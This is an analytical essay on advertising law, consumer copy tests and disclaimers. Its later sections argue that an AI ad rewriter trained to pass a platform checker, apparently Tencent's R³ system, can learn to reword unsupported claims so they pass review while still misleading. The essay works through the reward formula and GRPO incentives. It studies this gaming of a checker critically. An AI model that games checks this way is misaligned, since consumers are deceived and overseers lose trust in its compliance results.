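When the ad omitted "up to", 58.3% of respondents understood it to claim an unqualified 47%, compared with 45.6% when it included the phrase. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 26 percentage points, so the phrase may have changed how people described the ad. There is less evidence that it changed what they expected. People who saw "up to" were, if anything, slightly more likely to say that half or more of users would save about 47%, and their average estimate of the savings was only about one point lower.

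The boxed average did better, but not on every measure. It halved the share of people who believed that all or almost all users save 47%, from 26.3% to 13.0%. It also reduced the share who estimated the average saving at between 45% and 50%, from 40.4% to 26.1%, and raised the share who answered exactly 25%, from 6.2% to 26.1%. Yet the mean estimate hardly changed, from 37.1% to 36.2%. The other people in that group apparently guessed higher than their counterparts who had not seen the box. Hastak and Murphy do not explain this, and with groups this small it could be chance.

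Many respondents probably never took in the box, since only 30 of the 115 people who saw it could later recall both the box and its figure. Among those 30, 7% answered that, according to the ad, all or almost all users save 47%, compared with 27% of the rest. But 43% of the people who remembered the correct average thought the ad promised savings of 47% to at least half of users.

The study was limited to one print ad for one product, and mall shoppers are not a random sample of homeowners. With about 115 people per version, it could have missed moderate effects. Every version included some form of the savings claim, so the study can't show how much people would expect to save with new windows if the ad made no such claim. The interview setting may also have made the disclosure seem more effective than it would be in a magazine, since someone being interviewed has more reason to read a box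 at the bottom of a page than someone leafing through an issue.

The share of people who remain misled matters more legally than whether an edit made a statistically significant difference. When the ad included both "up to" and the average, 36.5% of respondents still described it as promising 47%, with no qualifier. Some of them may have understood the qualifier and not repeated it. But the share is well above the 10% to 22% that the FTC has accepted as a significant minority.

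When the FTC released the results, it advised that any advertiser who uses "up to" should be able to show that consumers are likely to achieve the maximum under normal circumstances. The agency had commissioned the test during its investigations of five window companies, which settled charges of making unsupported energy claims. One ad is a narrow basis for such a general rule. A furniture store's "up to 50% off", for instance, might leave a different impression, because shoppers know that sales cover different items at different discounts.

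The interviews also give some support to the FTC's assumption that consumers expect an advertiser to have evidence. About 61% of respondents believed that Bristol had done tests to support its savings claim, or 46% after a correction for people who agree with almost anything. But every version of the ad contained the word "proven", so the result does not show what people assume when an ad doesn't mention proof.

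### Disclaimers on testimonials

The FTC once accepted a disclaimer as a fix for a misleading testimonial. According to Harrison and Hailey (2009), advertisers could publish an unusually good result, such as a customer who lost 20 pounds in eight weeks, as long as they added a line like "results not typical".

The agency then paid for a test of whether such lines work. Hastak and Mazis (2003), in *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication*, showed 200 dietary supplement users a promotional letter for a supplement. Most of them also received a booklet of 18 testimonials about breathing problems, low energy and chronic pain. Some booklets had no disclaimer, and the others had one of four, in bold type inside a box on every page. These disclaimers were more prominent and more strongly worded than those in ordinary ads. One read, "These testimonials do not prove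 our product works."

None of the four disclaimers significantly reduced the share of readers who thought the booklet claimed that the supplement worked, or the share who thought it would work for at least half of the people who tried it. Among readers who saw no disclaimer, 88% found a claim of pain relief in the booklet, compared with 79% of those told that the testimonials proved nothing. Only one of the 132 people who saw a disclaimer mentioned it when asked what the booklet was about. When interviewers asked directly about a disclaimer, 27% to 48% recalled its gist, depending on the group.

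Each group had only about 35 people, so a gap of nine percentage points is about three readers. Hastak and Mazis acknowledge that they could have missed real differences because the groups were so small. They also note that 80% of the sample was 60 or older and that 18 testimonials is a lot. A disclaimer might work better in a shorter ad. But the disclaimers would have needed a very large effect to bring the share of misled readers down to 10% or 20%, and nothing in the results suggests one.

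In 2009 the FTC stopped letting advertisers rely on the disclaimer "results not typical". Jones Day's *The Effects and Implications of the Revised FTC Guides in Advertising* (2010) lists research on ineffective disclaimers among the reasons. Since then, advertisers whose testimonials present an exceptional result as typical have had to disclose clearly what buyers can generally expect. The FTC's *Life in the (Medi)fast lane* (2012), a blog post about a settlement over weight-loss claims, reminded marketers that "Results will vary" is no substitute for that disclosure.

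The boxed average in the Bristol ad was roughly the kind of disclosure the FTC now requires, and it had only a partial effect. The comparison is loose because Bristol's ad contained a headline promise and no customer stories. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about tools that add a required disclaimer and then treat the ad as corrected. The text can be accurate and meet the platform's rule while a large share of readers still take the original claim from it.

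### From lowering cholesterol to supporting it

A rewriter can also soften a health claim from "lowers cholesterol" to "supports healthy cholesterol", which sounds like a smaller promise and may satisfy a different regulator.

A 1994 law lets dietary supplement manufacturers state on a label, without FDA approval, how a product affects the normal structure or function of the body. They must notify the agency and print a disclaimer that it has not evaluated the statement and that the product is not meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. "Supports healthy cholesterol" can qualify as such a statement, whereas "lowers cholesterol" comes closer to offering a treatment. Manufacturers who use the milder wording do not need approval, but the FDA still expects them to have evidence for the claim.

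The labelling category has no legal effect on the FTC's review of advertising. FTC staff give almost exactly this claim as an example. In it, a supplement ad promises that a nutrient "helps maintain healthy cholesterol levels", and the company relies on research linking foods rich in the nutrient to lower cholesterol. Other ingredients in those foods might be responsible, and nobody has studied the nutrient by itself, although it would be possible to do so. The staff conclude that the company has not substantiated the claim.

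Hedging doesn't satisfy the staff either. A company with two flawed studies might write that "promising, preliminary" research shows its product "may be effective in reducing cholesterol". "Promising" and "preliminary" had already failed as a disclaimer in the POM case, and the staff consider "may" and "helps" inadequate too.

Mild wording can also imply the stronger claim. In another of the staff's examples, a supplement called "Cold Away" is advertised to boost the immune system and "help maintain a healthy nose and throat during the winter season", beside pictures of people sneezing. The ad never mentions preventing colds, but the staff think consumers would probably infer that the supplement does so, even without the name and the pictures. A rewriter could delete both, and the reference to noses, throats and winter would still suggest the same thing.

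Adding the FDA disclaimer does not solve the problem either. In a case against Daniel Chapter One, a supplement seller, the administrative law judge found that the disclaimer did not change the overall impression that the products prevented, treated or cured cancer.

These examples are lawyers' predictions about consumers, and the staff do not cite a copy test that compares "lowers" with "supports". Many shoppers may notice the difference. If they do, and the company has good evidence that its product keeps normal cholesterol normal, the softer claim would be a real correction. But under the FTC Act, the softer claim does not help a company with no evidence, however shoppers read it, because both versions make an objective claim about the body.

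### Edits that removed a claim

A comparison in the study of testimonials shows what a successful edit might look like. One group of respondents saw only the cover letter, which called the supplement "astonishing" but contained no testimonials and named no illness. Only 18% of that group thought the material claimed to relieve pain, compared with 88% of those who also read the booklet without a disclaimer. For breathing problems, the figures were 15% and 85%. The gap was smaller for energy, at 38% and 88%, perhaps because people expect any supplement to give them energy. Removing the testimonials had a far larger effect than any warning about them, but it also removed most of the sales pitch.

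Something similar happened in the Kraft case, where the administrative law judge found that both sets of ads claimed Kraft's slices had more calcium than imitation slices. The commissioners disagreed about the "Class Picture" ads, which did not mention imitations or show anything that invited the comparison. They also noted that the available consumer evidence did not support the judge's finding. So those ads still exaggerated the slices' calcium relative to milk but made no claim about competitors' slices.

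Kraft could keep advertising calcium. Flaum suggested two edits that would fully comply with the order. Kraft could state that each slice contains "the calcium equivalent of 3.5 ounces of milk", or it could add a prominent and unambiguous disclosure that processing loses calcium. Since 3.5 ounces is 70% of five, the first edit conveys the same fact as Kraft's footnote. But it replaces the misleading number, whereas the footnote left "five ounces" in the main message and viewers had to correct it themselves. No one appears to have tested the new wording on consumers, but it gives them much less to misunderstand.

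Disclosures can work under favourable conditions. The FTC once accepted that the text of an ad corrected a possibly misleading headline about a contest, because nobody could enter without reading the text. It also allowed the microwave maker Litton to put a minor qualification about a survey of repair technicians in fine print. In the same campaign, however, it rejected fine print as a remedy for a headline that misdescribed who had taken part in the survey. When the FTC ruled that no added wording could fix the slogan "Instant Tax Refund", an appeals court reversed that ruling.

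For weight-loss testimonials, the agency's staff recommend putting the numbers where readers will see them. In their example, a woman truthfully reports losing 16 pounds in eight weeks, but people in a trial lost an average of five pounds on the supplement and one pound on a placebo. The staff think that stating both averages in prominent type beside her quote is "likely to be effective". This disclosure is more informative than Bristol's box, which gave an average at the bottom of the page. But the staff are only predicting its effect, and the Bristol results suggest that an advertiser should test it before relying on it.

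A good disclosure can also fail when another part of the ad changes. The staff would probably accept a herbal tea ad that calls the tea an ancient digestive remedy and says, just as prominently, that there is no scientific evidence it works. If the company then adds a customer's story of instant relief from an upset stomach, consumers will probably conclude that the tea works, even though the disclosure hasn't changed.

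## When a fix cures a violation and when it displaces it

An edit *displaces* a violation when the checker rejected the old ad but accepts the new one, running the new ad would still breach the legal standard, and the breach comes from the flagged claim or the edit itself. The last condition excludes older problems elsewhere in the ad. If a lotion ad makes two unsupported claims and the rewriter deletes the one the checker flagged, the remaining claim is a violation the checker missed.

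The term is descriptive and has no legal effect. An FTC complaint concerns the ad that ran, and the agency need not prove anything about earlier drafts. A draft that failed review may not have broken the law, since the duty to hold evidence applies to claims a company publishes.

Displacement takes two forms, and two ads from Tencent, the Chinese internet company, help show the difference. *R³* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system for rewriting rejected video ads. It gives "Use this cream and look 20 years younger instantly" as an example of misleading exaggeration, and "Our course has successfully helped 5,000 students pass the exam" as an example of a prohibited quantitative claim.

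In the first form, the unsupported claim survives in new words, perhaps in a weaker version. For example, an ad claiming that a cream takes off 20 years might be changed to "Use this cream and look younger", which is still unsupported if the company has never tested the cream. In the second form, the edit creates a new breach. Changing "helped 5,000 students pass" to "most of our students pass" adds a claim about the pass rate, for which the company may have no evidence. A rough test for telling the two forms apart is whether someone who believed the old ad would have to accept the new claim. Anyone who believes the cream takes off 20 years must accept that it makes people look younger. Someone who believes the course helped 5,000 students pass doesn't have to accept that most students pass, because 5,000 could be a small fraction of those who took it.

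A cure ends the breach. The rewriter can delete the claim or narrow it to what the company's evidence supports. The company can also run a proper test before publishing, which makes the original wording lawful.

### Passing the checker and obeying the law

The checker's verdict and the ad's legality can combine in four ways. The examples in the table assume that the checker applies Tencent's published definitions and that American law determines whether the ad is legal.

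| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful** | "Includes weekly practice exams", for a course that includes them | "Helped 5,000 students pass", from a company with reliable records |
| **Unlawful** | "Helps skin look younger", from a company with no evidence | "Look 20 years younger instantly" |

A rewriter edits flagged ads so that the checker accepts them. The edit cures a violation if it makes an unlawful ad lawful, and displaces it if the ad remains unlawful because of the flagged claim or the edit itself. An edit can also make a lawful ad unlawful by adding a claim that the company can't support. Without seeing the earlier draft and the company's evidence, nobody could tell an ad with a displaced violation from an unlawful ad that the checker accepted at the first attempt.

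Regulators worry about both kinds of mismatch. *关于促进互联网平台广告规范健康发展的指导意见* (2025), a set of guidelines from Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局), lists unfair and unreasonable platform ad rules as a prominent problem alongside frequent false and illegal ads. It also encourages platforms to use AI in ad review.

### Why platforms use rules

The mismatch arises partly because the platform's instruction, "Do not cite statistics", is a *rule*, while Section 5's ban on deceptive practices is a *standard*. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is settled. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges what someone did. An advertiser may therefore not learn exactly what Section 5 required until the FTC has examined the ad.

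Rules have advantages for a platform that reviews millions of ads. Software can apply them quickly, and a small advertiser can see for itself whether its ad contains a number. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard when they can easily work out what the rule requires. But a rule that is easy to apply will usually forbid some harmless conduct and permit some harmful conduct. A platform could reduce these errors with a more detailed rule, for example by allowing statistics if the ad names a source. But if the rule concerns only the ad's contents, applying it still won't show whether the source is reliable.

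People can also learn the exact limits of a rule. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) uses the term *creative compliance* for obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In Britain, some financial firms avoided national insurance, a payroll tax, by paying large bonuses in shares. When the government extended the tax to payments in commodities traded on a recognised exchange, the firms switched to fine wine, which employees could also turn into cash.

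Company accounts offered similar opportunities. In the 1980s a British parent company had to include a subsidiary's debts in its own accounts if it owned more than half of the subsidiary's equity or controlled who sat on its board. Some companies therefore took exactly half the shares and appointed half the directors, but gave their own directors two votes each. This let them control the subsidiary while keeping its debts off their books.

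McBarnet attributes creative compliance partly to people's attitude to the law, which they treat as "a material to be worked on". A rewriter can produce the same pattern without that attitude if training rewards wording that passes the checker. It also has better information than a tax adviser. British accountants often asked tax officials for informal advice on hypothetical transactions, and they could use each answer to design the next scheme. A checker used in training gives the rewriter a result for every attempt.

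The comparison with tax is imperfect because a creative taxpayer can argue that the scheme is legal, whereas satisfying a platform's policy does not make an ad legal. The FTC could act against a displaced violation without a new rule because it already judges an ad by its net impression. British regulators adopted a similar principle, "substance over form", against creative accounting. But a broad principle has little effect if officials seldom use it. By 2001, according to McBarnet, the British accounting panel had only once used its power to make companies report the substance of their transactions, and that was against a small company.

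### China's ban on superlatives

Tencent's checker operates under Chinese law, which relies more on rules about wording than American law does. Article 9 of the *Advertising Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2021)*, in Sabio's English text, bans "national level", "highest level", "best" and similar wording. American law usually treats "the best cream" as puffery that needs no evidence. Under the Chinese rule, the word itself can make the ad unlawful, so deleting it can cure that violation even if the company has never tested anything.

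Other articles depend on facts that the ad does not show. Article 11 requires data, statistics and quotations to be authentic and accurate, and the ad must name their source. Article 28 treats an ad as false if it misleads consumers, and its examples include claiming false effects and using research or statistics that no one can verify. The provision on unverifiable data is close to the American substantiation doctrine, but neither article requires the advertiser to have its evidence before the ad runs, as the FTC does.

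Article 34 requires businesses that publish ads to inspect the supporting documents, and forbids them to publish an ad whose documents are incomplete. The FTC's statement on substantiation, by contrast, places its duty on advertisers and ad agencies. If Tencent counts as a publisher of the ads on its platform, as seems likely, checking an ad's wording alone would not satisfy Article 34. The rewriter that Chen and colleagues describe receives only the ad's text and the policies it violated, though Tencent may inspect documents at another stage.

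Even the ban on superlatives has an exception that depends on evidence. In 2023, China's national market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), issued guidelines that interpret the ban in light of its purpose. Covington's *SAMR Issues Guideline on Absolute Terms in Advertisements* (2023) describes that purpose as protecting consumers' right to accurate information. The guidelines (SAMR, 2023) permit absolute terms in factual statements about sales or market share that are limited to a specific time and place, but an advertiser who cannot prove such a statement faces the usual penalties.

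Sellers soon used the exception by inventing categories small enough for their products to win. 李, 倪 and colleagues (2026) describe such ads in *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun. One example is a phone that ranks first in sales among Android phones priced from 3,000 to 3,500 yuan, on one shopping platform, during one sale. Chinese critics call these "radish-hole" citations, because the category is made to fit the product, like a hole dug for one radish. The lawyers argue that even an accurate ranking of this kind could count as false advertising, since it makes buyers think the product leads its market.

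These ads are displaced violations that didn't require a language model. An unqualified "No. 1" breaks the rule on superlatives. Adding qualifiers brings the ad within the exception, but the message is still misleading. The commentary gives examples but no count, so it's unclear how common the practice was, though it was common enough that SAMR issued further guidelines on June 3, 2026. Article 13 of those guidelines withdraws the exception for rankings that cover an area smaller than a province or an industry narrower than the official classification, and for products that have no national or industry standard of their own.

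One drawback of the new rule is that a bakery truthfully advertising the highest sales in its city can no longer use the exception, even if its customers would find the information useful and understand it correctly.

SAMR also forbids advertisers from using small or faint text to limit a claim about a product's performance (Article 11 of the 2026 guidelines). 李 and colleagues give the example of a hand wash advertised in large letters on the front label as inhibiting 99.9% of bacteria. According to the back label, the figure applies only to one species, after a minute of contact with the undiluted product in a laboratory.

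### "Helped 5,000 students pass the exam"

Suppose 12,000 people have taken an exam course and the company's records show that 5,000 passed. Suppose also, in the company's favour, that readers take the number in the original ad as a count of people who took the course and passed. The ad is then probably lawful in the United States, but it breaks Tencent's policy on quantitative claims. The following hypothetical rewrites all remove the number.

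| Rewrite | What readers may take from it | Do the records support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Our course has helped many students pass" | A large number of students took the course and passed | Yes |
| "Most of our students pass" | More than half pass | No, about 42% do |
| "Our course raises your chances of passing" | Students do better with the course than without it | No, a count of passes has no comparison group |
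| "Take our course and pass the exam" | Students who take the course will pass | No |
| "Our course includes practice exams marked by a tutor" | What the buyer receives | The course materials would show it |

The second, third and fourth rewrites each create a new breach, because they replace a claim the company could prove with one it can't. A checker that looks only for figures, superlatives and absolute terms might accept all three. The fourth also risks breaking Article 24 of China's Advertising Law, which bars education ads from promising, even by implication, that students will pass.

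The first rewrite is lawful for this company, but suppose a rival invented its figure of 5,000 and knows of only 40 students who passed. The rival's ad would get the same edit, and "many students" would still be an unsupported claim, only a vaguer one. Whether the edit displaces a violation depends entirely on the company's records.

The edit also removes information from the honest company's ad. A reader could have asked about the 5,000 students, compared the figure with a competitor's, or complained to a regulator if it turned out to be false, but "many" is hard to compare or challenge. After the rewrite, the company with 5,000 successful students and the rival with 40 have identical ads, so buyers can't use the ads to tell them apart. The first company's most useful claim would be "5,000 of our 12,000 students passed", but it contains two figures, so it is probably the one the checker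 is least likely to approve.

A platform could still reasonably restrict all numbers, because invented statistics are persuasive and it may be unable to check them. The full policy may also allow documented figures, since the definitions Chen and colleagues publish are simplified and their instructions to the model mention exemptions. But a rewriter without access to the documents couldn't tell which figures qualified.

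Chinese law has a more precise solution for numbers, at least on paper. The 2026 guidelines treat the company's own count as "self-proved content", so the ad need not name a source, but the company must be able to prove the figure. If the company hired a research firm to survey its students, the result would be "cited content", and the ad would have to name the source. Mok (2026), in *Guidelines for Law Enforcement Relating to Cited Content in Advertisements*, translates the definition of cited content as material produced by someone other than the advertiser. Article 5 of the guidelines, quoted in the second part of the commentary by 李, 倪 and colleagues (2026), also requires a representative sample. These rules let accurate numbers stay in the ad but require adequate evidence for them.

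### "Look 20 years younger instantly"

The cream ad starts from a claim that no test is likely to support. A rewriter could tone it down in steps:

1. "Use this cream and look 20 years younger."
2. "Use this cream and look years younger."
3. "This cream helps skin look younger."
4. "This cream leaves skin feeling softer."
5. "Treat yourself to our new cream."

The first three rewrites are weaker versions of the original claim, since anyone who believed the original would have to accept them. A company with no evidence about its cream's effect on appearance can't support any of them. The second might count as puffery in some settings, but if the ad also shows wrinkles disappearing, readers will probably take it as a claim about the cream's effect. The checker would probably reject the first for exaggeration and might well accept the third.

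The third version could mislead more people than the original. Few adults expect a cream to remove 20 years instantly, and those who don't believe the ad aren't deceived by it. Many more might believe that a cream helps skin look younger and buy it for that reason. A copy test could show whether this happens. If it does, toning down the ad has left it with an unsupported claim that more people believe.

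The fourth version could cure the violation by narrowing the claim. A small test with volunteers would probably be enough to support it. The fifth cures the violation by removing any factual claim about what the cream does.

Whether either fix cures the violation depends on the rest of the video. Tencent's system rewrites the speech and on-screen text, then reproduces the speaker's voice and the original layout. Chen and colleagues deliberately limit their work to violations in the text. If the video shows a lined face becoming smooth, viewers may still come away with the old claim even when the wording is "Treat yourself to our new cream", just as replacing one word did not remove the calcium claim from Kraft's commercials.

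A rewriter might also try to make the softer claim more persuasive with phrases that contain no numbers or superlatives. "Dermatologist-tested" would be a new factual claim, which would be false if no dermatologist had tested the cream. In China, "repairs damaged skin tissue" could violate Article 17, which bars medical terms in ads for ordinary products.

### Gaming a checker and improving an ad

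Computer scientists study a more general version of this problem. People who know how a classifier will judge them can improve the quality it is supposed to measure or improve only their appearance. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a student graded on a test and homework. Studying raises both scores. Cheating raises the test score, and copying answers from the internet raises the homework score. The teacher sees only the scores and wants a grading formula that makes the student study.

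Whether the teacher can get the student to study depends on what the student can gain by switching effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of studying adds 3 points to each score, while an hour of cheating adds 4 points to one score and an hour of copying adds 4 to the other. A student who replaces an hour of study with half an hour of each gets 2 points on each score instead of 3, so the teacher can make studying worthwhile by weighting the scores equally. If cheating and copying each add 8 points an hour, the same switch yields 4 points on each score, and no formula that rewards higher scores will make the student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a formula that makes the student study exists exactly when the student cannot gain by such a switch.

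A cream company can spend effort on testing its product or on rewording its ad. Testing doesn't change the ad's text, which is all that a text-based checker evaluates. Moving an hour from testing to rewording therefore doesn't hurt the company in review and may get the ad accepted, so no scoring formula based on the ad alone rewards testing. The company may have other reasons to test, such as fear of the FTC or a wish to sell a cream that works.

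*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines the distinction formally. Gaming changes the classifier's prediction, *Ŷ*, but leaves the true label, *Y*, unchanged. Improvement changes both. For ads, *Ŷ* is 1 if the checker accepts the ad, and *Y* is 1 if the ad is lawful.

An edit that cures a violation raises both *Ŷ* and *Y* from 0 to 1. If the edit only rewords the unsupported claim, *Ŷ* rises and *Y* stays at 0, which is gaming. Rewording a lawful ad that the checker wrongly rejected also counts as gaming, because *Y* was already 1, but it harms no one if the new wording is supported too. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that calling something gaming often reflects the point of view of whoever runs the system. The edit from "5,000 students" to "most of our students" is worse than gaming, because *Ŷ* rises from 0 to 1 while *Y* falls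 from 1 to 0.

Their measure of a whole system is the average change in *Y*:

*I* = (average of *Y* after people respond) − (average of *Y* before)

Suppose a rewriter gets 100 rejected ads past the checker, and 40 of them were originally lawful. If 55 are lawful after the rewrite, *I* is 0.15, so the system has improved the ads on average, though 45 are unlawful. If only 30 are lawful afterwards, *I* is −0.10. The checker accepts all 100 ads in both cases, so its acceptance rate doesn't show whether the rewriter made the ads more or less lawful overall.

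Unlike copying homework, which teaches a student nothing, rewording an ad can make it lawful, because a narrower claim needs less evidence. It is hard to know which changes do this. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier to encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. A rewriter would therefore need to learn both which edits change what consumers believe and what the company can prove.

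A check on wording may sometimes encourage better evidence indirectly. In one of their examples, a classifier uses only a feature that has no effect on the true label, yet people still improve because changing that feature together with one that matters is easier than changing it alone. A rule that ads must name their source might work the same way, because a company with a real study can easily name it, while a company that invents one risks exposure. The effect would weaken if a rewriter could supply plausible citations on request.

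In the mathematical model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), improvement is least attractive to people who have almost passed. They choose a manipulation that takes little effort but might fail over an improvement that takes more effort but would certainly work. If advertisers behave similarly, an advertiser whose ad is one word away from approval will change the word rather than run a clinical trial to support its claim.

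### The argument and its weak point

The case for expecting displaced violations can be set out in steps:

1. The checker's verdict depends on the contents of the ad, and the company's evidence is not among them.
2. Whether the ad is lawful depends on that evidence and on the net impression the ad gives consumers.
3. Training rewards the rewriter for edits that pass the checker and keep the advertiser's message.
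4. Some rejected ads have a message that the company cannot support, and the rewriter can find a wording that still conveys it and passes.
5. Therefore, some rewrites that pass are unlawful.

The first three premises are not enough without the fourth, so the fourth is the one to dispute. If the checker rejected every wording that conveyed an unsupported message, the rewriter could pass only by dropping the message, even if its training strongly favoured keeping it.

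There are good reasons to accept it. A message can be worded in a huge number of ways, and the "Cold Away" example showed how an ad can promise to prevent colds without mentioning prevention. Under Tencent's grading criteria, an edit also gets full marks if it preserves the core marketing message and only replaces prohibited terms with "compliant synonyms", and zero if it loses key product information. If the unsupported claim is the core message, an edit that rewords the claim may score higher than one that removes it.

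Tencent's engineers tell the model that studies failed rewrites to look for a related problem they call "pseudo-compliance", such as replacing "No.1" with "First Choice". But they apply the term to rewrites that the platform's detection model still rejects, so a rewrite that passes detection but lacks evidence for its claim would count as a success.

The argument implies that displacement should sometimes happen, but not how often. Estimating the rate would require copy tests of a sample of rewritten ads, along with the evidence for the ads' claims. Chen and colleagues measured whether rewrites passed and stayed fluent and faithful to the original, not whether they displaced violations.

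A platform could try to avoid the problem by making its policy much stricter than the law. If every ad the policy permits were lawful, a checker that applied it perfectly would never accept an unlawful ad, even without seeing any evidence. This works for total bans, since a platform that refuses all ads for a drug will not run an unsupported claim about it, but it works poorly for ordinary products. Tencent's four published categories forbid advertising a documented count of students, but none of them clearly forbids "helps skin look younger". A policy that closed every such gap would have to ban nearly all factual claims about what products do, including true ones that help people choose.

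Defenders of these tools can also point out that platforms promise acceptance, not legality. Taboola's button, for example, offered a higher chance of approval, and a platform that keeps such a promise has not misled its advertisers. But the rewritten ad may still mislead consumers, and in practice acceptance and legality are easy to confuse. Tencent instructs its model to act as an expert in both advertising laws and platform policies, and to make edits that "completely eliminate any suspicion of violation". An advertiser who receives a "compliant" version from such a system could easily assume that it complies with the law.

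Advertisers remain responsible for their evidence. The FTC expects a company to be aware of the reasonable interpretations of its ads. China's 2026 guidelines treat AI-generated data and conclusions as the advertiser's own content, which it must be able to prove, and 李 and colleagues conclude that the company has to review the output itself. These rules determine who is liable for a bad rewrite, but they prevent one only if somebody compares the new wording with the evidence before accepting it. If the exam company accepts "most of our students pass" without checking its records, it will replace a claim it could prove with one that those records contradict.

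## How a model is trained to rewrite rejected ads

The rewriter that might turn "helped 5,000 students pass" into "most of our students pass" begins as a general-purpose language model. Tencent's engineers generate example rewrites, fine-tune the model on them, and then use reinforcement learning, with most of the reward given for passing the platform's own checker. Chen and colleagues publish the scoring formula, so readers can calculate which rewrites the training encourages.

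### From a rejected video to a list of edits

Software first separates the voices in a rejected video from the other sound and extracts the spoken and on-screen text. The rewriter receives this text and the policies the video violated, but no evidence from the company.

The system splits the text into sentences at punctuation marks. The rewriter returns a list of pairs, each containing an original sentence and its replacement, and the system swaps in the replacements without changing anything else. If an exam-course video has 20 sentences and only one mentions the 5,000 students, the list should contain one pair.

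The prompt includes an instruction to keep replacements similar in length to the originals. The system has to fit the generated speech into the existing video, and although it can adjust pauses and stretch the audio, a much shorter sentence would be harder to fit. The length instruction probably makes the rewriter more likely to replace a claim than to delete it.

### Learning from failed attempts

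Fine-tuning requires thousands of rejected ads paired with good rewrites. Tencent's engineers thought it impractical for people to produce the rewrites, because the policies are long and change quickly, and annotators often disagree about how to interpret them. They instead used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which could fix the easier ads with an ordinary prompt.

For harder ads, Gemini keeps revising its failed version until the checker accepts it. A language model then compares the last failed version with the accepted one and writes a short lesson about what made the difference. Another model decides whether to keep, revise or discard each lesson. Gemini receives the stored lessons only when its first attempt at an ad fails, because they tend to make it rewrite heavily.

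The instructions for writing these lessons, which warn about "pseudo-compliance", are the best evidence that Tencent tries to prevent superficial fixes. One sample lesson recommends deleting words like "Ultimate" instead of replacing them with synonyms. Chen and colleagues don't report how often swaps such as "First Choice" for "No.1" failed.

The same prompt also includes a question about how a successful rewrite "cleverly avoided the violation point". A rewrite counts as successful only because the checker accepted it, so some lessons may teach the model to displace violations rather than remove them.

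The lessons raised Gemini's compliance rate on the test ads from 77.05% to 84.84%. But it edited 8.63 sentences per ad instead of 6.24, and the share of its rewrites that were fluent and faithful to the original fell from 97.98% to 89.41%.

### The reward formula

The model that Tencent trains is Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training set contains about 11,000 ads. Fine-tuning teaches the model the policies and the format of the edit list, but it only teaches the model to imitate fixed examples. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes eight versions of each edit list, and each version receives a reward:

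*R* = λ₁·*R*_for + λ₂·*R*_com + *R*_com·(λ₃·*R*_edit + λ₄·*R*_coh)

The λs are weights, which change between two stages of training.

| Part of the reward | What earns it | Weight in stage one | Weight in stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R*_for (format) | A readable edit list that quotes the original sentences exactly | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *R*_com (compliance) | 1 if the platform's own checker accepts the rewritten ad, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5 |
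| *R*_edit (minimal edits) | 1 for up to seven edited sentences, less for more | 0 | 0.4 |
| *R*_coh (coherence) | The share of edited sentences that a language model judges fluent and faithful to the original | 0 | 0.5 |

If the rewriter edits *m* of the ad's *n* sentences and *m* is more than seven, *R*_edit is 1 − (*m* − 7)/(*n* − 7). For 12 edits in a 20-sentence ad, that is 1 − 5/13, or about 0.62. Because *R*_edit has a weight of 0.4, the five edits above the threshold lower the total reward by about 0.15 points. Tencent's engineers chose seven because a lower threshold led to more rejections and a higher one led to unnecessary edits.

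*R*_com appears twice in the formula, the second time as a gate, so a rewrite that fails the checker gets no reward for being brief or faithful. Without the gate, the model could get reward for leaving a rejected ad almost unchanged. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this design in *GDPO*. They found that a model may optimize an easy goal even when a harder one has a larger weight, and that making the reward for the easy goal conditional on meeting the harder one worked better.

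In stage one, the rewriter earns points only for format and compliance, which encourages it to rewrite boldly. Stage two adds the rewards for restraint and coherence. According to Chen and colleagues, a model penalised for edits from the start tends to change too little to fix the harder ads.

### What half a point can do

The following calculation of the formula's incentives is not a finding of Chen and colleagues. Suppose that in stage two the rewriter has to fix the sentence "Use this cream and look 20 years younger instantly" and produces three kinds of replacement.

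| Replacement | Assumed verdicts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Use this cream and look 20 years younger" | The checker rejects it | 0.1 |
| "Treat yourself to our new cream" | The checker accepts it, but the coherence judge finds that it loses key product information | 0.1 + 5 + 0.4 + 0 = 5.5 |
| "This cream helps skin look younger" | The checker accepts it and the judge finds that it keeps the message | 0.1 + 5 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 6.0 |

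If the company has no evidence that the cream affects how skin looks, the rewrite that scores 6.0 displaces the violation. The rewrite that scores 5.5 removes it, as long as the rest of the video doesn't make the same claim.

Half a point seems trivial beside the five points for passing. But the training method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does not use the raw rewards. It compares each rewrite with the others in its group of eight. In the standard version, a rewrite with reward *r* receives the training signal

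*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes the model more likely to produce rewrites with a positive *A* and less likely to produce those with a negative *A*. If four rewrites fail and earn 0.1 each, and the other four earn 6.0 each, the mean is 3.05 and the standard deviation is 2.95, so *A* is −1 for the failures and +1 for the rest. If all eight pass, with four earning 5.5 each and four earning 6.0 each, the mean is 5.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so *A* is again −1 for the lower-scoring four and +1 for the rest.

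In the second group, every rewrite earned the five points for passing, so those points cancel out. The whole signal comes from the half point for coherence, and it is as strong as the signal from the 5.9-point gap in the first group. Training then makes "helps skin look younger" more likely and "treat yourself" less likely.

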